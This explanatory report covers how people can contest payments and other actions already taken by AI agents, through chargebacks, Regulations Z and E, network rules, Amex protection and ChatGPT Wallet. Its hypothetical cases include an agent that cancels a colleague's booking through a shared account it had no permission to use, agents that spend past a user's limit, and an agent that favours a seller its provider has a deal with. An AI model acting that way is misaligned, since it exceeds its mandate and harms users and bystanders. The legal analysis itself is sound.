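# Contesting what an AI agent has already done: reversal, appeal and delay

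## What changes when an agent acts instead of recommending?

An AI agent is a system that carries out actions for someone, beyond giving answers or advice. It can pay a bill, book a flight, cancel an order or sell shares. The person or firm it acts for is its user, and the company that builds or runs it is its provider. The user's instructions and limits make up its mandate. Anyone else the action affects is a third party, such as a seller, a payee, or a bystander harmed by a deal they took no part in. When an agent gets something wrong, the result already exists by the time one of these parties wants it changed. Most of the ways to change it are older than AI agents. Card networks, banks, exchanges and courts built these remedies to deal with human error and fraud, and the remedies differ a good deal in whom they help.

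### Advice and action

If a chatbot recommends a bad hotel, the user can ignore it and no booking is made. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) calls the harms of text-only systems "blunted" because a person still has to read the output and act on it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a chatbot's failure as informational and an agent's as operational. A form that an agent has submitted or a payment it has triggered still stands after the conversation ends.

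When an agent acts instead of recommending, the result stands unless somebody objects in time and wins, whereas a recommendation has no effect unless the user accepts it.

Objecting to an action is also harder than declining a recommendation, because other people have already responded to the action. A hotel that accepts a booking takes the room off sale and may turn away the next caller. Undoing the booking then costs the hotel something, unlike ignoring a suggestion, and the hotel can fairly reply that it relied on the deal. Once the agent has paid, the customer must also persuade someone to return the money, instead of simply refusing to pay.

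*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems, found that when AI harms identifiable individuals, they usually start the challenge themselves. But they first have to notice the harm, and agents can make that difficult. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian observe that an agent missing some fact typically makes an assumption and goes ahead without telling anyone or recording it. They attribute this partly to how developers score agents. On one database test in the benchmark AgentBench, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked.

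An agent could ask for approval before it acts. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required users to approve purchases when it launched in 2025, according to *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents in finance for the research centre FinRegLab. An approval prompt turns the action back into a recommendation, at least for the user. But Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that constant requests for approval produce fatigue and superficial consent, and that a request arriving after payment "records consent too late". The prompt also reaches only the user, not other people whose plans the action upsets.

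### The hotel example

In a hypothetical case, a user asks her agent for a quiet hotel room for at most $200. The hotel the agent chooses is full, so it cancels a provisional booking held by the user's colleague, which it can reach through their employer's shared travel account. It then books the freed room for a non-refundable $180, and the room turns out to be above a nightclub. The colleague had paid nothing yet, but the booking was worth $120 to him, meaning that $120 would fully compensate him for losing it.

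The user has lost $180, minus whatever a noisy room is worth to her. The colleague has lost $120 and never used the agent. Whether the hotel did anything wrong depends on how it described the room.

The agent could cancel the colleague's booking through the shared account, but that did not mean it had permission to. Shi and DiFranzo likewise point out that, in office software, access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel someone else's meeting.

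### From instruction to finality

The user's options for dealing with her $180 payment depend first on how far it has got. Most of the names for the stages appear in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* from CPMI, an international committee of central banks.

A payment starts with a payment order, in which the payer tells a bank to pay. Under the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, the state's text of the US rules for wire transfers, the payer can cancel the order if the cancellation reaches the bank early enough for the bank to act on it before accepting the order. Someone whose agent sent the order while she was asleep may not find out in time to cancel it.

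The next step in a card payment is authorisation, when the bank that issued the card approves the transaction. Mastercard's *Glossary* places this step before clearing and settlement. The term can mislead, because the bank's approval of a $180 charge does not establish that the user gave her agent authority to buy this particular room. Much of the argument about agents concerns payments that the bank authorised but the user did not.

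Cancelling is still easy at this point. In its 2024 guide for merchants, Visa defines an authorisation reversal as a message that cancels the approval, and Akurateco, a payments software company, explains that the reversal releases the hold on the customer's money. But the seller's side has to send the message, so the user needs the hotel to cooperate.

During clearing, the banks exchange and reconcile their records of the transaction and may net off what they owe each other. Card sellers often submit their sales in batches. Elavon, which processes card payments for merchants, tells them to void or reverse a sale while its batch is still open instead of refunding it. Once the batch has closed, merchants usually issue a refund, a second payment in the opposite direction that leaves the first on the books. Strictly, a refund is compensation, a new payment that offsets the harm, whereas a reversal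 cancels the original action and puts the parties back where they stood. A user who gets her $180 back may not care about the difference, but it matters when conditions change between the two payments. For example, Elavon reminds merchants that a refunded customer must receive the full amount originally debited, including any change in the exchange rate.

Settlement discharges the debt between the banks. Some transfers are still provisional at this point, which in CPMI's usage means that a party keeps the right, by law or agreement, to revoke them. After the money for a card payment has moved, the cardholder's bank can also return a disputed sale to the seller's bank through a chargeback.

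Once a payment is final, the payer cannot reverse it through the payment system. CPMI defines final settlement as "irrevocable and unconditional" and as occurring at a legally defined moment. In practice, according to the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Payments and payment systems*, the payment cannot be returned without the recipient's permission. The payer can then ask for a refund, negotiate compensation, or sue.

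The New York rules make a wire transfer hard to cancel once the payee's bank has accepted it. The sender can cancel only if that bank agrees or a system rule allows it, and only if the order was unauthorised or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid someone who wasn't entitled to the money, or paid more than was due. Even then, the bank can recover money from the payee only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. Unless they have agreed otherwise, the sender also owes the bank its losses and expenses, including lawyers' fees, whether or not the cancellation succeeds. Had the user paid by wire, her booking would probably not qualify, because the agent paid the right hotel once, at the agreed price, and the rules don't cover its bad judgement about noise.

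There also isn't always time between the stages. Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large transfers, settles each payment immediately, and the payment is final once processed, according to *Appendix B*, the glossary of a US bank examiners' handbook.

Even if the hotel refunds the $180 tomorrow, the colleague will still have no room, because he never made a payment that anyone could reverse. Restoring his booking takes a separate action, which works only while the room is still free.

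### Four kinds of dispute

"The agent shouldn't have done that" can mean quite different things, and the meaning decides which rules apply.

A thief might link a stolen card to his own agent and use it to buy things. Legal agency requires one person to agree that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other to agree to do so. The cardholder never agreed to this, so the agent was not acting for her in law. Existing protections handle this case best. Quick and colleagues note that US statutes limit how much consumers can lose to unauthorised card charges and electronic transfers.

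An agent that exceeds its mandate is harder to deal with, because the user did appoint it. Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who allows an agent up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. A human agent who picks a $95 courier over a $75 postal service has probably acted reasonably if the post has been unreliable, but one who spends $150 would have to pay the extra $50 himself. That remedy fails for software, which faces no legal penalty and has no money of its own, so the user, the provider or the seller has to bear the $50. At present the user tends to bear it first. Quick and colleagues report that US card and bank protections generally exclude payments by a person whom the consumer authorised to use the card, so the consumer takes the initial loss and must pursue that person directly. Many of the people they consulted thought a faulty AI agent should be treated the same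 way, leaving the user and the provider to settle the loss between them.

An agent can also keep to its mandate and still produce a result the user didn't want. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, so staying within the user's limits doesn't always settle whether the agent acted properly. However, the shopper may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. Other unwanted results involve no disloyalty. An agent sent to buy groceries just after an outbreak of bird flu has to choose between very expensive eggs and no eggs, and a reasonable person could defend either choice. A user who complains about that choice has a weak case, particularly against a seller who delivered what it promised.

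The user's complaint about the hotel falls somewhere between the agent exceeding its mandate and only disappointing her. She can't dispute the $180 price, which is under her $200 limit, but "quiet" is vaguer. The agent exceeded its mandate if she meant "quiet" as a condition, but if she meant it as a preference to weigh against price and location, the agent stayed within its mandate and chose badly. Agency law fills such gaps with implied authority, which covers what an agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. Under that test, the answer depends largely on whether the hotel's listing mentioned the nightclub.

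The colleague's complaint doesn't depend on any of this. If the room had been silent, the user would be delighted to be $20 under her limit, and the colleague would still be out $120. He could argue that nobody told the agent to cancel other people's bookings, but he has never seen the mandate and has no obvious right to see it. Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have neglected this side of agency because their standard picture includes the user and the agent but not the people the agent deals with.

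Shi and DiFranzo found a similar gap in what developers and researchers publish. They reviewed 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about systems that act for people. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of them. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it was about the general design of contestable AI rather than a running agent. Another 28 described such a route only partly. A single coder did the main classification, and Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail. A company may well have a complaints desk that its engineers never write about, but a colleague whose booking was cancelled would still have to find it and know that an agent was involved.

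### Five questions for any redress system

Shi and DiFranzo propose seven questions that follow an action from the original permission to a challenge. The last two deal with redress. One covers what someone can repair and how soon, and the other covers who may challenge the action and with what remedy. Neither question covers who holds the money during the dispute or who has to prove the case. Those two points can easily decide whether anyone bothers to bring a $180 claim. A list that starts from the completed action needs five questions.

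1. Who may object? The user can complain to her bank. A card dispute, in Visa's account of the process, begins when the cardholder files it, so the colleague has no way in.
2. Until when? The user will hear the music on her first night. The colleague may learn nothing until he reaches the front desk, and a deadline that runs from the date of the cancellation could pass before he gets there.
3. Who holds the money meanwhile? The hotel may keep the $180 until the dispute ends, or the user's bank may give her provisional credit, which is money it returns while it investigates. Whoever is waiting for the money has more reason to settle for less.
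4. Who must prove what? The user may have to show that she asked for a quiet room, or someone else may have to show that she agreed to this one. If the agent kept no record, the side that carries the burden will probably lose.
5. What is restored? A refund gives the user her $180 and the colleague nothing. The hotel can reinstate his booking only if the room is still free. After that he needs $120 from somebody, and it isn't obvious who owes it to him.

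## Can a card payment made by an agent be charged back?

A cardholder can dispute a payment her agent made through the same card network process she would use for one she made herself. Neither Visa nor Mastercard publishes a dispute category for agents, according to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, from the newsletter of the software company TinyFish. The user with the noisy hotel room therefore has to file her complaint under a category meant for purchases people make themselves. The category largely determines whether she gets her $180 back and who pays it.

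### How a chargeback works

The user first tells the bank that issued her card what went wrong. According to *How to fight chargebacks*, a guide for merchants, the bank then gives her provisional credit and takes the money back from the seller. She therefore has the $180 back from the hotel while the dispute is open.

Her bank also picks a reason code, which records the grounds for the claim. On Visa, 10.4 covers an online payment that the cardholder calls fraudulent, and 13.3 covers goods or services that were not as described. Mastercard's nearest equivalents are 4837 and 4853. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chargeback software to merchants, points out that these codes depend on the cardholder's claim, not on the agent's role. The bank will probably file the dispute as fraud if the user says "I never booked this", and as a complaint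 about the service if she says "my agent booked it, but it isn't the quiet room I asked for".

The hotel can accept the loss or reply with evidence, and the evidence it needs depends on the code. To answer a fraud claim, it has to show that the user took part in the purchase. Visa's optional programme for this, Compelling Evidence 3.0, identifies online payments that the cardholder took part in but now calls fraudulent. Sellers have less evidence when an agent makes the purchase. Chargeflow notes that the device and internet address usually belong to the agent's platform, and that there is no browsing history of a shopper comparing rooms. If the user complains that the room wasn't as described, the hotel would send its listing, the booking confirmation and its cancellation terms instead.

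To settle a dispute early, Mastercard first asks the seller for a refund, a voucher or evidence that the cardholder made the purchase, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*, a manual for bank software. A seller that doesn't respond faces a formal chargeback, which it can contest by sending the charge back with documents, a step called second presentment. KYE Protocol's *Mastercard Chargeback Standards* explains that if the two sides still disagree, the case goes to pre-arbitration and then arbitration, where Mastercard rules on the documents. A seller that has no record of what the user asked the agent for can't easily make up for the missing record at that stage.

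The deadlines favour the cardholder. Chargeflow's *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship* gives the usual filing window on Visa as 120 days, and up to 540 in specified cases. Adyen, a payment processor, gives sellers 9 days to answer a dispute over a payment processed locally in the US or Canada, and 18 days elsewhere. A guest has plenty of time to dispute the charge for a noisy room within 120 days, but a small US hotel that checks its dispute notices every two weeks could miss the 9-day deadline and lose without having replied.

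A dispute also costs the seller far more than the bank. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025) puts the seller's average cost at $128 in outside fees and internal work. A US bank spends about $9 to $10 on each dispute it processes. If the hotel's costs match that average, it ends up $308 worse off if it loses the dispute and keeps only $52 of the $180 if it wins. It may therefore be tempted to leave the claim uncontested even when it has a good defence.

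### Who bears a fraud loss

By default, the seller bears the loss on a disputed online payment. The seller can use 3-D Secure, a check in which the cardholder's bank confirms that the person paying is the cardholder. If the check succeeds and the cardholder later reports fraud, the bank generally bears the loss.

Agents tend to fail this check. FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, explains that the bank's software examines up to 150 pieces of data about the device and the shopper's behaviour, and normally lets a purchase through without further proof. An agent running in a data centre has no typing rhythm and touches no screen, so the software requires proof that a human is present, such as a code sent by text message. The agent can't receive the code, and the payment times out.

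The networks are working around this by registering agents and giving them tokens, which stand in for the real card number. Suresh, who heads this business at the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that when an agent identifies itself properly and pays with a correctly issued token, the cardholder's bank generally carries the fraud risk under existing rules. The cardholder can also confirm a purchase herself. Visa used passkeys, which let a cardholder approve a payment on her own device, for every purchase in a programme of live agent payments in Europe.

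Suppose a thief links the user's stolen card to his own agent and books the room. If the payment used an authenticated token, her bank would probably bear the $180 loss. If the thief's agent typed her card number into the hotel's website, the hotel would probably bear it. The user should get her money back either way.

Authentication protects the hotel much less when the user's own agent picks a bad room, because the liability shift covers only fraud. Suresh says today's frameworks don't clearly assign the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction or buys the wrong item. The shift does, however, give the bank a financial reason to code an ambiguous complaint about an agent as "not as described" rather than as fraud. On an authenticated payment, the bank may have to cover a fraud claim itself, whereas the hotel bears the loss if the service wasn't as described.

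### Regulation Z

US cardholders also have rights that don't depend on the card networks. Regulation Z, the federal rule that governs disputes over consumer credit cards, treats several complaints as "billing errors". The relevant ones here are charges made without authority and charges for goods or services that the consumer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Debit cards fall under Regulation E, which has its own test of authority.

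According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, a credit card payment is authorised if the person who made it had any of three kinds of authority: actual, implied or apparent. Actual authority comes from the user's instructions, and implied authority fills the gaps in them. Under apparent authority, someone who lets another person act for her can be bound by a deal that the other side reasonably believed she had allowed, even if she had privately forbidden it.

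Suppose the agent had paid $230 for the room despite the $200 limit, which it had no actual authority to do. The user had linked her card to it and told it to book hotels, and the hotel couldn't see the limit. Goodwin thinks the rule "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. The user could reply that the hotel didn't rely on any appearance of authority, because it thought it was dealing with her directly. Chargeflow notes that regulators haven't applied the definition to AI agents, so the question is open. Still, a user who chose the agent and gave it her card has a much weaker fraud claim than the victim of a thief.

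The second kind of billing error fits "the agent bought the wrong thing" better, because the consumer can admit that she sent the agent to book a room and still say that she didn't get what she should have. Goodwin says this gives consumers more room to back out of an agent's purchase, and that the bank must credit the consumer after a reasonable investigation. In practice, the seller then bears the loss.

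But "as agreed" refers to the deal with the hotel, and the hotel never saw what the user told her agent. If the listing promised quiet rooms, the user has a good claim, just as she would if she had booked it herself. If the listing mentioned the nightclub, the hotel delivered what it sold, and her complaint is about the agent. If the listing didn't mention noise at all, the two sides can argue over whether a hotel should warn guests about a nightclub downstairs.

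She might also argue that she never accepted the room, which is easier if she hears the music at check-in, refuses the key and goes elsewhere. If she stays three nights and then complains, the hotel can say that she accepted it. The hotel can also point out that she agreed, through her agent, to a non-refundable rate.

Goodwin's lawyers expect some consumers who merely dislike what the agent chose to claim that it was "not delivered as agreed", which the briefing calls "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". They also give an example of a reasonable complaint. An agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The airline is ready to fly her as promised, so "not delivered as agreed" fits badly. She could call the purchase unauthorised, arguing that any sane instruction to buy a ticket includes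 the condition that she can use it. That might persuade a court, but her bank would have to decide it using a form that has no place for the question. According to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*, none of the published evidence categories covers "was this what you meant?"

### Visa's rules on agents

Visa's public rulebook now covers agents directly. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April 2026. Mastercard's public transaction rules still didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons compared the two rulebooks that spring. Mastercard has handled agents through separate products, such as Agent Pay.

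The current Visa rules, dated 24 October 2026, reportedly cover agents in section 4.1.23. According to Chargeflow's summary, a provider must get the cardholder's consent and check her identity before its agent stores a card or acts on instructions. The instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may buy only what meets the criteria she set. An order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days after processing. Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for any action a registered provider takes, as though she had made the payment. TinyFish quotes the similar wording "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" from Visa's rules.

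Read literally, this rule makes it very hard for the user to dispute her registered agent's booking as fraud, because Visa treats the booking as hers. She can still dispute it for other reasons, as she could if she had booked the room herself. For example, if the listing promised a quiet room and the room was noisy, she can claim that it wasn't as described.

The rule is harsher on a user whose agent breaks its limits. If the agent paid $230, its provider would have broken Visa's requirement to stay within her criteria. Visa could disqualify the provider from the programme, but that wouldn't get her the extra $30 back. According to Chargeflow, the section makes her answerable for the agent's actions and includes no procedure for disputing them. She would have to use the ordinary dispute categories or pursue the provider separately. Goodwin notes that complying with network rules doesn't protect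 a provider from a customer's claim that it broke its contract or exceeded its authority.

It's also unclear how far the rule binds the user. Visa describes its rulebook as governing the financial institutions that take part in its system, and it refers cardholders with questions about a payment to their own bank. A private rulebook can't override federal law, so if a court decided that an agent over its limit had no authority under Regulation Z, the user would keep her statutory protection whatever rule 4.1.23.10 says. The companies involved would then have to settle who bears the loss. Chargeflow adds that Visa hasn't said how a bank should weigh the rule in a particular case.

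PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reported that Visa was developing dispute and chargeback rules specifically for agents. According to Chargeflow, the October edition of Visa's rules still sends agents' purchases through the normal dispute process.

The responsibility rule covers only registered providers. If the user gives her card number to an unregistered agent that books through the hotel's ordinary website, the rules for online card payments apply, and the hotel may never learn that an agent was involved.

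### American Express and ChatGPT Wallet

American Express promised in April 2026 to cover some agent mistakes itself. It is unusually well placed to do this because, as it said in the announcement, it acts as the cardholder's bank, the network and the seller's bank. It can therefore see both ends of a payment and refund a customer without another bank's agreement.

Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, Agent Purchase Protection applies only to US credit cards that the company issues. The agent must be registered and must send American Express a statement, authenticated by the cardholder, of what she wanted to buy. Eligible errors include purchases that deviate from this statement. The cardholder must first start a return with the seller where possible. The protection can then cover the full price and other reasonable costs that the error caused her directly.

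Under these terms, the user would have a strong claim if her agent had paid $230, because the bill would show that it had exceeded her $200 limit. She would ask the hotel for a refund, and if it refused because the rate was non-refundable, she could claim the full $230 from American Express. American Express might also pay for her taxi to another hotel if it accepted that the agent's error caused the expense.

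The actual booking is a harder case. American Express may refuse claims when the stated intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. "Quiet" isn't one of its examples but has much the same problem. If the user had asked for a room "not above or next to a bar or nightclub", American Express could check the address, and she would have a much stronger case. Few people will think to give that instruction unless they have already had a noisy room.

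She also shouldn't count on this protection yet. American Express said in April that it would offer it "in the future", with full terms to follow, and reserved the right to change them. The protection requires a developer kit, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced American Express's first integration of that kit on 13 November. The integration is a step towards having agents that qualify, but it doesn't mean the protection is in force.

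ChatGPT Wallet is designed to prevent disputed purchases rather than pay for them afterwards. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and first offered it to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers through its personal agents, called "dots". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes how it works. The agent assembles the purchase, and the user reviews the items, total and card. She approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of what she authorised. The network then supplies a token for the payment, so neither the agent nor the seller gets her real card details.

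The user keeps her card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, and the seller still controls returns. According to Chargeflow, the terms of OpenAI's wallet state that OpenAI isn't the merchant and doesn't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it to. OpenAI may share its records of the purchase. The user's approval covers only the seller, items, amount and delivery details shown to her, and the wallet must get her approval again if a key detail changes.

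With this wallet, an agent that tried to pay $230 would have to show her the price first, and she could refuse. For the noisy room, she would see the hotel's name and a price of $180, and she would probably approve it unless the screen mentioned the nightclub or she looked up the address. Her approval would be good evidence against a fraud claim, but she could still say that the hotel had misdescribed the room.

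American Express's protection against agent errors may be of little help to someone who pays through ChatGPT Wallet. If the company treats the purchase she approved on the screen as her authenticated intent, the agent bought exactly what she intended and she has no error to claim for. If it instead uses her original request for a quiet room, she has to show that "quiet" is something the company can verify. The protection is most useful to people who give an agent precise limits and let it buy alone, which ChatGPT Wallet doesn't currently allow. That may change. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

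Neither the American Express terms nor ChatGPT Wallet helps the colleague. The terms cover costs that a cardholder incurs directly, and she didn't incur the cost of his lost $120 booking. ChatGPT Wallet asks for approval of purchases, and cancelling his booking wasn't a purchase.

### What the seller can lose

Even if the hotel mentioned the nightclub in its listing, honoured the booking and had the room ready, it can still lose the $180. It also bears the cost of the dispute, and it can't resell the room because the night has passed. Suresh thinks sellers can often win cases in which the shopper just doesn't like what the agent bought, but they have to contest each one. When there is no signed record of what the shopper authorised, Suresh calls a disagreement between shopper and agent a "coin flip" and says banks tend to side with the cardholder.

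Sellers also worry about customers who lie. A guest who changes her plans can claim that her agent acted against her instructions, and the hotel can't know what she told it. With ChatGPT Wallet, the guest approves the exact booking, which gives the hotel evidence against a false claim. The hotel has much less evidence if she only gave her agent a standing instruction to "find me somewhere nice".

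A dispute counts against the seller even if the agent caused it. Visa divides the total of a seller's fraud reports and disputes by the seller's settled online sales. The Paypers reported that Visa's threshold for an excessive ratio was due to fall from 2.2% to 1.5% in April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the standard rule applies to a seller in the US, Canada, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region only if it also has at least 1,500 fraud and dispute records in a month. One of Mastercard's programmes starts at 100 chargebacks a month and a 1.5% ratio. A single hotel with one disputed booking is far below these thresholds, so they matter mainly to hotel chains, booking sites and large shops.

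Purchases by agents could noticeably raise a seller's dispute rate. Chargeflow gives an invented example of a seller whose customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders. If agents place a fifth of its orders and customers dispute 6% of those, the overall rate rises to 1.68%. Nobody yet knows whether agent purchases will produce a dispute rate near 6%, but the example shows how a seller could pass 1.5% without any change in its products or service. Goodwin warns that sellers with high chargeback rates risk penalties or the loss of their payment processors. An insurer or software vendor may reimburse the disputed sale, but the dispute still counts toward the seller's rate.

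Making the seller pay seems reasonable when its listing was misleading, since it wrote the listing and could have fixed it. Goodwin advises merchants to show the user clear terms, including refund policies, before the agent completes a purchase. That would help if the agent missed the nightclub because the hotel mentioned it only on another page, but not if the agent read about the nightclub and booked anyway. In that case the agent's provider controls the software that made the mistake, but Chargeflow finds no network rule that makes the provider liable for the chargeback. The provider therefore has less reason to fix the agent than it would if it paid for the errors.

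Sellers can try to change this by contract. Goodwin says large merchants can shift the risk of authorisation disputes to the company running the agent, while smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power. For example, a big hotel chain might get that company to cover disputed bookings, but an independent hotel probably has to accept the company's terms or try to keep agents off its site. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers already try to keep agents off theirs.

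## When must a bank correct a transfer that an agent made?

If the agent pays the hotel with a debit card or directly from a bank account, the user has fewer grounds for a dispute than with a credit card. Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, requires her bank to investigate and correct certain errors in electronic payments. A disappointing purchase isn't one of those errors, so the regulation gives her no claim against her bank if her complaint is about a nightclub. If the agent used a debit card, she can still ask for a chargeback under the card network's rules.

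The regulation also protects only consumer accounts. Goodwin explains that if a company's agent pays a supplier, state commercial law applies instead. The company may have agreed with its bank on a security procedure for checking payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is generally bound by the order even if nobody authorised it.

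### What counts as an error

Under *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, part of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation E, an error can be an unauthorised transfer, an incorrect transfer, a transfer missing from a statement, a calculation or bookkeeping mistake by the bank, the wrong amount of cash from a machine, or a transfer that the bank hasn't properly identified. A customer's request for documents or an explanation also counts, so someone who doesn't recognise a payment her agent made can ask about it first and then has 60 days from the bank's reply to dispute it.

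A badly chosen purchase is probably not an "incorrect" transfer under Regulation E. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, imagines an agent that uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The transfer is incorrect if the bank sends the restaurant ten times the price, but if the bank pays the price of the order, the transfer matches the agent's instruction, even if that instruction was foolish. Calling such a transfer incorrect would make banks cover their customers' bad purchases, and Regulation E has no counterpart to the credit card rule on goods "not delivered as agreed". An agent's user will therefore usually have to argue that the transfer was unauthorised.

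### How much the customer can lose

Even when the bank agrees that a transfer was unauthorised, the customer may bear part of the loss. Her share depends largely on how fast she reports a lost or stolen "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, from the government's online code of regulations, sets three levels:

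- If she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the loss or theft, she bears at most $50.
- If she takes longer, she bears at most $500.
- If she hasn't reported an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can also lose the full amount of any later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

A customer's liability can depend as much on the order of the payments as on their size. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of a customer who learns on Monday that someone has stolen her debit card but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. She is liable for $50 of the first payment and $450 of the second, which brings her to the $500 limit. If the thief had spent the $600 on Tuesday and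 the $100 on Thursday, she would be liable for only $150, because a prompt report would have stopped only the smaller payment. Her liability is the same whether the thief shops in person or links the card to his own agent.

If no access device was lost or stolen, the customer is not liable for transfers made up to the 60th day after the statement. She can be liable for the full amount of any later transfers that the bank shows she could have prevented. The 60-day limit therefore puts her most at risk when someone takes small amounts every week, which an agent could easily do without her noticing.

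The bank can't raise these limits by contract or on the grounds that she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. Benton adds that the card networks' rules typically spare consumers any loss from unauthorised debit card payments, with some exceptions. All of these protections apply only if the payment was unauthorised.

### A claim from first report to final answer

In the earlier example, the agent pays $230 for the room despite the $200 limit. This time it uses the user's debit card, and she complains to her bank that she never authorised the payment. If the bank uses all the time it is allowed, the claim takes more than three months from her first call.

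| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 May | The agent pays the hotel $230. |
| Friday 29 May | The bank sends the statement that shows the payment. |
| Tuesday 2 June | The user phones the bank to dispute it. She had until 28 July. |
| Tuesday 16 June | After 10 business days, the bank must either decide the claim or give her provisional credit. |
| Thursday 18 June | If it credited her on the 16th, it must have told her the amount and date by now. |
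| Monday 31 August | The bank's 90 days run out, and it must finish investigating. |
| Thursday 3 September | If it finished on 31 August, it must report the result by now. |
| Friday 11 September | If it rejected her claim and gave five business days' notice on the 3rd, it takes the money back. |

Banks usually have 45 days to investigate an error, or 90 for debit card purchases from merchants, transfers that started abroad and accounts less than about a month old. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* extends the longer period to mail and telephone orders, so that period probably covers an online booking too. On a new account, the first deadline is 20 business days instead of 10.

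The user can spend the provisional credit while the bank investigates. The bank may hold back up to $50 if it has good reason to think the transfer was unauthorised, so she might get only $180 at first. It may also ask her to confirm a phone complaint in writing within 10 business days, and if she doesn't, it can keep investigating without giving her any provisional credit. Missing that deadline could cost a user who is short of money more than losing the dispute would.

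The bank can't wait for the letter before it starts investigating. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, it also can't make her contact the merchant first, even if a card network's rules allow that. The CFPB found that one institution had failed to investigate reasonably when it rejected claims only because the customer had bought from the same merchant before. A bank that rejected every complaint mentioning an AI agent, without checking whether someone had hacked the agent, would probably be making a similar mistake.

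In a dispute about authorisation, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer. If it can't, it must treat the transfer as unauthorised, as *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains. But the bank may need to prove only that she gave the agent her card, even if she can show that she set a $200 limit. It also may not have to track down her instructions. If the documents she wants are held by a company with which the bank has no agreement, the bank can just tell her so. She should therefore save the agent's record of the $200 limit and send it with her complaint.

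If the bank finds an error, it has one business day to correct it. If it finds none, it must explain why in writing and give her copies of the documents it relied on if she asks. When it takes back the provisional credit, it must keep honouring her cheques and regular payments for five business days without charging her for the resulting overdraft. She can't restart the process by repeating the complaint, but she can still sue.

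On these facts, the bank will probably reject her claim in September.

### Did the agent have authority?

The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by a person other than the consumer, "without actual authority", from which the consumer gets no benefit. This definition seems to favour the consumer at first, because an agent with a $200 limit had no actual authority to spend $230. Unlike the credit card rule, it doesn't consider whether the agent appeared to have authority.

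But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the access device to, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the permission she gave. If she lends her brother her debit card to spend $200 and he spends $230, she has to recover the $30 from him. Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI agents and considers the dispute between customer and bank "largely settled".

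This rule is sensible because the customer picked her brother and knows what she told him, whereas the bank saw only a valid card. People could also easily cheat a bank that had to refund every payment that broke a private promise.

A user gains little by arguing that the exclusion does not apply because she gave her card to an AI agent and not to a "person". Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. But an unauthorised transfer must also come from a person other than the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, the payment looks like her own. If the agent's provider made the payment, the exclusion applies because the provider is an organisation to which she gave her card. If no person made the payment, it does not meet the definition of an unauthorised transfer.

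A more promising argument depends on what she gave the agent. If she typed in her card number, she gave it a means of spending everything in the account. But if her bank had issued a payment token with her $200 limit and then let a $230 payment through, she could fairly say that she had given the agent access only up to $200 and that the bank knew it. The bank couldn't use the usual excuse that it didn't see the limit. No court decision or official guidance in the CFPB's material settles that case, but it would be odd to treat the two situations alike.

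Lande considers whether the user might have given up her card details because of fraud. According to the CFPB, a customer hasn't "furnished" access if a fraudster tricked her into sharing it, so the exclusion doesn't apply. Lande asks whether a consumer might say that she shared her card only on the understanding that the agent wouldn't buy 260 of anything. That argument probably fails if the provider honestly believed its agent worked. But if the provider promised a spending limit it knew didn't exist, the user would have a serious argument that she never freely gave it access.

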